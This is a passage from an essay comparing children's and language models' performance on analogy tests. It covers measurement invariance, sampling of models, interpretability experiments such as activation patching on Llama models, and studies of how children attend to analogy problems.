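If ρ is 0.8, the 120 answers are equivalent to 120 / (1 + 19 × 0.8) ≈ 7 independent answers. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to only about 11. In the invented Mantel-Haenszel example, the result would no longer be significant if the 100 models were five models that each took the test 20 times and gave much the same answers each time.

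The false-alarm check that Zeinfeld and colleagues ran doesn't solve this problem, because it replaced the chatbots with people who had each taken the test once. A fairer check would take six people and copy each person's answers 20 times. The chatbots' 48% on item 6 could mean that three chatbots nearly always got it right and three nearly always got it wrong. If 92% of students get an item right, the chance that three or more of six random students miss it is about 1 in 110. That could happen by luck on one of 22 items, but a score of 48% across 120 independent answers almost certainly couldn't.

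Using more models helps only if they differ. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit included 869 distinct ones, covering 50 combinations of model family and size. Paquin and Jain report that difficulties estimated from two random halves of the models correlated at 0.99, but each half contained models closely related to those in the other. Difficulties estimated from older and newer models correlated at 0.83, which is probably a better guide to how well the results would hold for a new model.

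Some researchers create variation artificially. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a questionnaire without assigning them a character, most of the answers were identical every time, even at settings meant to make the output more random, so they had the models answer as invented people. Li and colleagues instead filled in the first answer at random and let the model continue from there. Both methods produce enough variation to run the statistics, but the researchers introduced that variation themselves. Telling a model to solve analogies like a seven-year-old would mostly test what it has learned about seven-year-olds.

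It is more convincing to test many unrelated models and count model families rather than copies of the same model. *CogBattery* (2026) includes 54 models from 23 families and compares the correlations between cognitive tasks in models and in people. Two working-memory tasks correlated at 0.32 in people but only 0.08 in models. The models' scores were very reliable, so random error can't explain the difference. Another pair of tasks correlated at 0.44 in models and 0.06 in people. This suggests that task scores are related differently in the two groups, and the first step of an invariance test checks for this kind of difference.

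Even among unrelated models, differences in size can inflate correlations between tests. In *CogBattery*, the dimension that explained most of the variation in scores correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count. Larger models and older children do better at most things, so researchers should account for size and age before they interpret a correlation between two tests as a sign of a common ability.

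Items can also be tested without a population of models. Säuberli and colleagues treated each model as a single test-taker on a scale based on people's answers. The human data predict how likely a person of average ability is to solve each item, and a model should show roughly the same pattern if the scale applies to it. The predictions matched people's actual results almost perfectly, but matched the models' results only weakly.

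This seems the best solution to the sampling problem if the question is whether one model's score means the same thing as a child's. Repeated runs then help, because they show more precisely which items that model tends to get wrong. The result wouldn't apply to other models. A bad match would be a strong reason not to compare the model's scores with the children's, though a good match wouldn't prove that they use the same ability.

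### Whether to abandon human tests

In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues go further, arguing that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests of traits that distinguish one model from another. Some human traits might be meaningless for models, and models might have traits that people lack.

They also argue that many comparisons between models and people were almost certain to find a similarity. On a personality questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, average human scores on the five traits lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. If half the questions for a trait are scored in reverse, a model that gives the same answer to every question ends up near 3 and looks human. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl's principle that a good test puts a theory in "grave danger" of being refuted. By this standard, equal total scores on an analogy test are weak evidence of a shared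 ability. Predicting which items a model will fail is a more informative test, because the prediction could much more easily be wrong.

Some researchers accept the main defense of current practice, which is that AI benchmarks are useful for ranking models. But they point out that these rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. A comparison between people and a model on one test may therefore not hold on another.

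They acknowledge that their own proposal also faces the sampling problem. A test designed for models has to be calibrated on some population of models, and it isn't clear what that population is or how long it would stay relevant when new models appear so quickly. A test made only for models also couldn't show whether children and models share an ability, because there would be no children's scores to compare.

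Their 2023 paper took the more moderate position that human tests can be informative about models if researchers first establish the similarity case by case. This seems more reasonable for analogies. The newer paper also points out that researchers can change what a model knows and test it again. They can't control a child's knowledge so precisely, but they could train several models on the vocabulary of an analogy test and see whether scores rise.

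### The missing test for analogies

No published study appears to have checked an analogy test for measurement invariance or differential item functioning (DIF) between children and language models. The closest is the chemistry and entrance exam study, which Zeinfeld and colleagues believe is the first to apply DIF methods to chatbots' test results.

Thousands of Dutch children have already answered the same word analogies, so the difficulty in such a study is finding enough models. For an item that half the solvers get right, the standard error of its difficulty on the Rasch scale is about 2/√n, where n is the number of independent solvers. With the eight models in the Dutch study, that is 0.71, so even an item that is a full unit easier for models than for children could not be distinguished from chance. With 50 unrelated models, the standard error is 0.28, which is small enough to detect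 a difference of one unit clearly, but perhaps not a difference of half a unit.

The models would also have to overlap in ability with the children. The best models of late 2026 would probably solve nearly all the items, leaving almost nothing to compare. Researchers would need many smaller or older models, and the findings might not apply to the strongest ones.

These tests would also need anchors. Picking the items whose difficulty differs least between children and models, as Dhar and colleagues did when comparing languages, would hide any advantage that models have on every item. A better choice would be items whose words and relations nearly all the children and models know, according to a separate check. If models then had an advantage mainly on the other items, vocabulary would be a likely explanation.

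## Evidence about how each solver reaches an answer

In 1983 the psychologist Susan Embretson distinguished a test's nomothetic span (how its scores relate to other measures, such as school grades) from its construct representation (the mental processes, strategies and knowledge that produce the answers). Correlations and checks for item bias rely on the scores, so they can't show which process produced an answer.

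One way to study how solvers reach an answer is to predict which items they will find hard. If people solve analogies by working out a relation, items with obscure relations should be harder. Paquin and Jain tried to predict difficulty on the MMLU exam, and their results suggest that this approach has limits. Even a statistical model that used a numerical summary of each full question and its options predicted only about 13% of the variation in difficulty. Watching solvers work, and interfering with that work, gives more direct evidence.

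### Equal scores and similar answers

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens. To illustrate with words, "pen lamp" should continue with "pen" after "dog cup dog" (an ABA pattern) and with "lamp" after "dog cup cup" (ABB).

In some training sets, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a network could memorize which tokens were A's without checking whether the third token repeated the first. Networks trained this way scored near 100% on new sequences of the same kind, as did networks trained on tokens that could play either role. The researchers then swapped the roles, using the A tokens as B's and the B tokens as A's, which does not affect a solver that compares tokens. Among networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, those trained on flexible roles still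 did well, but those trained on fixed roles failed.

Similar answers can be misleading too. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared adults' answers to 846 open-ended word analogies (A is to B as C is to what?) with those of six models. The researchers ranked about 2.2 million words by similarity to C, ignoring A and B. The top 0.1% of this list contained 84% of people's answers and 89% of the models'. Overall, similarity to C predicted both groups' answers better than arithmetic on word vectors, which also uses A and B.

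As with the C-only test, this doesn't mean that either group answers by association, because a good answer is often close to C, just as "queen" is close to "king". Earlier researchers suggested that people fall back on association when they are rushed or confused. That can't explain why models show the same pattern.

Vector arithmetic better predicted which answers human raters preferred. This held for vectors from a separate word database, but much less for the models' own internal vectors. Liu and colleagues conclude that a formula can be the best description of good analogies without describing how anyone produces them.

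### Where young children look

The eye-tracking evidence that young children start with C includes a 2016 study by Jean-Pierre Thibaut and Robert French. *Children's Failure in Analogical Reasoning Tasks* (Glady, French and Thibaut, 2017) reports that five- and six-year-olds in earlier studies organized their search around C and looked at A and B significantly less than adults did.

A child who chooses "egg" because it goes with "chicken" would look at the problem in this way. But so might a child who starts with C because the question is about C, or one who needs only a glance to see how a horse is related to a stable. Eye movements show what information a child takes in, but not how she uses it.

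Glady and colleagues therefore tried to change where children looked. In their first experiment, children did better when they had to concentrate on A and B at the start of each problem. This suggests that neglecting the first pair had caused some of their errors, since looking at it for longer doesn't teach a child any new facts. The result also makes it more plausible that KiVA's verbal questions helped preschoolers by making them study the example. A second experiment that directed children's attention had a contrasting result, so looking at the first pair is probably not enough. The researchers suggest that young children may also have trouble combining the information.

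Children's errors may also have different causes at different ages. *The Role of Perceptual Interference, Semantic Interference, and Relational Integration* compared two kinds of distractor in scene analogies. When the relations were simple, three- and four-year-olds had more trouble with distractors that looked similar, while five- and six-year-olds had more trouble with those related in meaning. Two children with the same score may therefore need different help.

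### Altering what happens inside a model

With models, researchers can intervene more precisely. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of numbers. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model is open, researchers can record and change the vectors while it runs.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, used a method called activation patching on two Llama 3.1 models:

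1. Give the model prompts with a consistent relation, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and record the average output of one attention head.
2. Give it a prompt with the relation broken, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?"
3. Run the broken prompt again, replacing that head's output with the recorded one.
4. Measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.

If it rises a lot, the head helps produce the answer. Adding the outputs of the most effective heads gives a "function vector". Inserting the function vector for antonyms can make a model continue "fast:" with "slow", without any examples.

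A function vector for "antonym" depends on the format of the question as well as the relation, so it isn't purely the model's concept of "antonym". Multiple-choice questions produced similar function vectors whether they asked about antonyms or categories.

The researchers then looked for heads that represented a relation in the same way regardless of format. For each head, they compared its outputs for every pair of prompts and checked whether they were more alike when the two prompts shared a relation. The best head scored 0.75 out of a possible 1 for verbal relations such as "antonym". For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16.

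Opiełka and colleagues link this to models' trouble with unfamiliar alphabets. The larger Llama model got 98% of questions such as "Monday → ?" right, so it didn't need a general representation of "next" for familiar lists. It solved 35% of letter-string problems with the ordinary alphabet and none when 10 or 20 letters had moved.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The method can find only representations with a fairly simple geometry, as the researchers acknowledge. Their "next" problems also included two different tasks: naming the day after Monday, which requires recall, and finding the letter that follows an asterisk in a row, which requires searching the prompt. The researchers expect people to use one shared abstraction for both, but they did not test people.

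### A representation the model may not use

The follow-up paper *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations in four models. In each model, the five attention heads that represented relations most consistently were all different from the five that had the most effect on the answer.

They also gave the models prompts that mixed antonyms with French translations, then added a vector for "antonym" to see whether the models would then favor antonyms. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which continuation gained most when they added each kind of vector. The "concept vector" combines the heads that represented relations most consistently.

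| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Antonyms in French | Start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice antonyms | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The model therefore has a fairly abstract representation of "antonym", and researchers can use it to change the answer. But the attention heads that carry this representation are mostly not the ones that normally drive the answer. The representation may help the model recognize the relation before other heads act on it, or it may be a backup that rarely affects the answer. In the 2025 study, the models sometimes represented the right relation and still gave a wrong answer.

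Finding a concept inside a model is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. The results also suggest that a model may use partly different processes to choose an answer and to write one, so changing the format of an analogy test could change what the test measures.

### Symbol-like processing

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B handles ABA and ABB patterns. The model completed 95% of them correctly after two examples. Researchers had used such patterns in 1999 to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. Taylor Webb, whose group had defended GPT-3's analogical reasoning, worked on both this study and the one with small networks.

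Suppose one prompt contains "dog cup dog" and another contains "cup dog dog". Both examples end in "dog", but it plays the role of A in the first and B in the second. The researchers copied activity at the final "dog" from one prompt into the other. Copying the output of certain heads pushed the model toward the answer that the other rule would give. Since the word was the same in both prompts, these heads must have carried information about its role.

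The researchers identified three groups of attention heads. Those in early layers mark the role of each word, those in middle layers predict which role comes next, and those in later layers retrieve the word with that role. When they switched off the most important heads in any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off unimportant heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left.

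This is much closer to inferring and mapping a relation than to word association. However, as in the baboon experiments, the only relation tested was sameness, and the main analyses covered only problems the model got right. The representations of roles also kept some trace of the particular words. The middle-layer heads are also largely the ones that produce function vectors (the two measures correlate at 0.82), and Opiełka's group found that function vectors depend on the format. The processing may therefore depend on how the problem is presented, even if it doesn't depend on the words.

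Li and Webb used a similar intervention on their small networks. They changed the activity at the third token from its typical ABA value to its typical ABB value, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the other rule. The answer switched 98% of the time in networks trained on flexible roles and almost never in those trained on fixed roles, although both had near-perfect scores. Some networks with small vocabularies began to switch only long after their accuracy had leveled off, which means that they had changed how they solved the problem.

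### Two ways for a model to fail an analogy

Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked inside three models as they solved problems such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They kept only analogies for which the model could supply both facts, and dropped those it could solve without B (here, Jane Austen) or without the whole first pair. The disputes over children and apes led to the same two checks.

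The researchers first blocked the final position, where the model produces its answer, from drawing directly on particular words. Blocking A made little difference, but blocking B or C in the middle and upper layers often changed the answer. By the time the model has processed B ("Jane Austen"), its vector for that name can already include the relevant information from A (*Persuasion*). A child who never looks at A has no other way to get that information, so a model's "attention" and a child's gaze are not equivalent.

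The researchers also tried to repair wrong answers. They replaced the first pair with one from a problem that the model had solved, such as another book and its author. This corrected between 32% and 38% of the errors, depending on the model, which suggests that the model had not extracted the relation from the original pair. For the remaining errors, they copied the vector for B into the position of the word "as", which corrected another 26% to 38%. In these cases, the vector for B apparently contained the needed information, but the model had not transferred it to "as".

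Together, the repairs corrected between 50% and 62% of the errors. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers reported the best result from many combinations of layers. The first repair also covered only three relations. Still, the results show that models, like children, can fail an analogy even when they have learned both facts.

Lee and colleagues also report that they could read the relation from a model's vectors more often when the model answered correctly. This is weaker evidence, because their method inserted the vector into a new prompt that named the other member of the pair. Given a vector for "Jane Austen" and the title *Persuasion*, a model could work out "author of" even if the vector didn't encode that relation.

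### Changing the meaning and order of the material

Many of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can't run these experiments on them. Researchers can still change the problem and see which solvers are affected. In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) tested 194 adults, mostly undergraduates, and several models on problems that link words to symbols. In one, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". The expected answer is c c.

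GPT-4 and Claude 3 did not differ significantly from the adults on the standard problems. The table shows what happened to their scores when the researchers changed the material.

| Change | Adults | Claude 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rows in a different order | Little change | Clear drop | Clear drop |
| One irrelevant row added | Down about 25 points | Down about 25 points | Down about 25 points |
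| Words replaced by unrelated words | Down about 15 points | Down about 50 points | Down about 60 points |

Without words, the adults and GPT-4 got about 90% right and Claude about 80%, so both models could complete the pattern from the symbols alone. Both made more errors when unrelated words were added. The adults mostly ignored words that were obviously useless, but when only the last word was unrelated, they were misled too and scored about 50 percentage points lower than without words.

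In a second experiment, the answer depended on what the words meant. For example, the number of symbols might match an animal's number of legs, and the type of symbol might show whether it was a mammal. Claude did not differ significantly from the adults in any of the four versions. But each version had only 14 to 16 adults, so the experiment could have missed sizable differences. In the version with a single category to find, Claude's odds of giving the expected answer were less than half the adults' (p = 0.06). GPT-4 did badly when the number of symbols mattered, probably because it had trouble counting.

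Musker and colleagues conclude that models show one way analogical reasoning could work, but probably not how it works in people. The models' sensitivity to order and to unrelated words supports this conclusion, at least for the models tested, which are now old.

### Whether the same ability requires the same process

Musker's group thinks it reasonable to call a system competent at analogies if it reliably does as well as people without relying on memorization or other confounds, even if it does so in a different way. They think whether human-level competence requires a humanlike process is a philosophical question that experiments can't settle.

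The best reason to care about the process is that it affects what a score predicts. The small networks that had memorized tokens did perfectly until someone swapped the roles. This difference in process showed up in their answers after the swap, so a researcher who required the same pattern of success across many conditions, and not just the same total score, would have caught it. But researchers may not think of the condition that matters, and studying the process can suggest which conditions to try.

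Requiring the same process leaves open how similar the processes must be. Li and Webb also trained networks without attention heads, and their intervention switched these networks' answers 100% of the time. The two kinds of network have different components, but both seem to represent a token's role and use it to choose the answer. Whether that counts as the same process depends on how detailed the description is.

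A strict requirement would also separate children from adults. If searching around C is a different process from starting with A and B, then many six-year-olds don't have the ability adults have, and an analogy test can't measure how that ability develops. That conclusion may be right for three-year-olds who match cards by variety, but it seems wrong for a six-year-old who solves the problem once someone draws her attention to the first pair.

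The same pattern of success seems the better standard for comparing scores, provided that the conditions include changes to the relation itself. A solver whose answer changes correctly with the first pair is using that pair, whatever its internal process. If children and models also find the same changes difficult, there is a reasonable case for treating their scores as measures of the same ability. Musker's problems would be a good place to start, because many ten-year-olds could do them. Testing ten-year-olds on these problems could show whether unrelated words mislead them as little as they mislead adults, or as much as they misled Claude 3.
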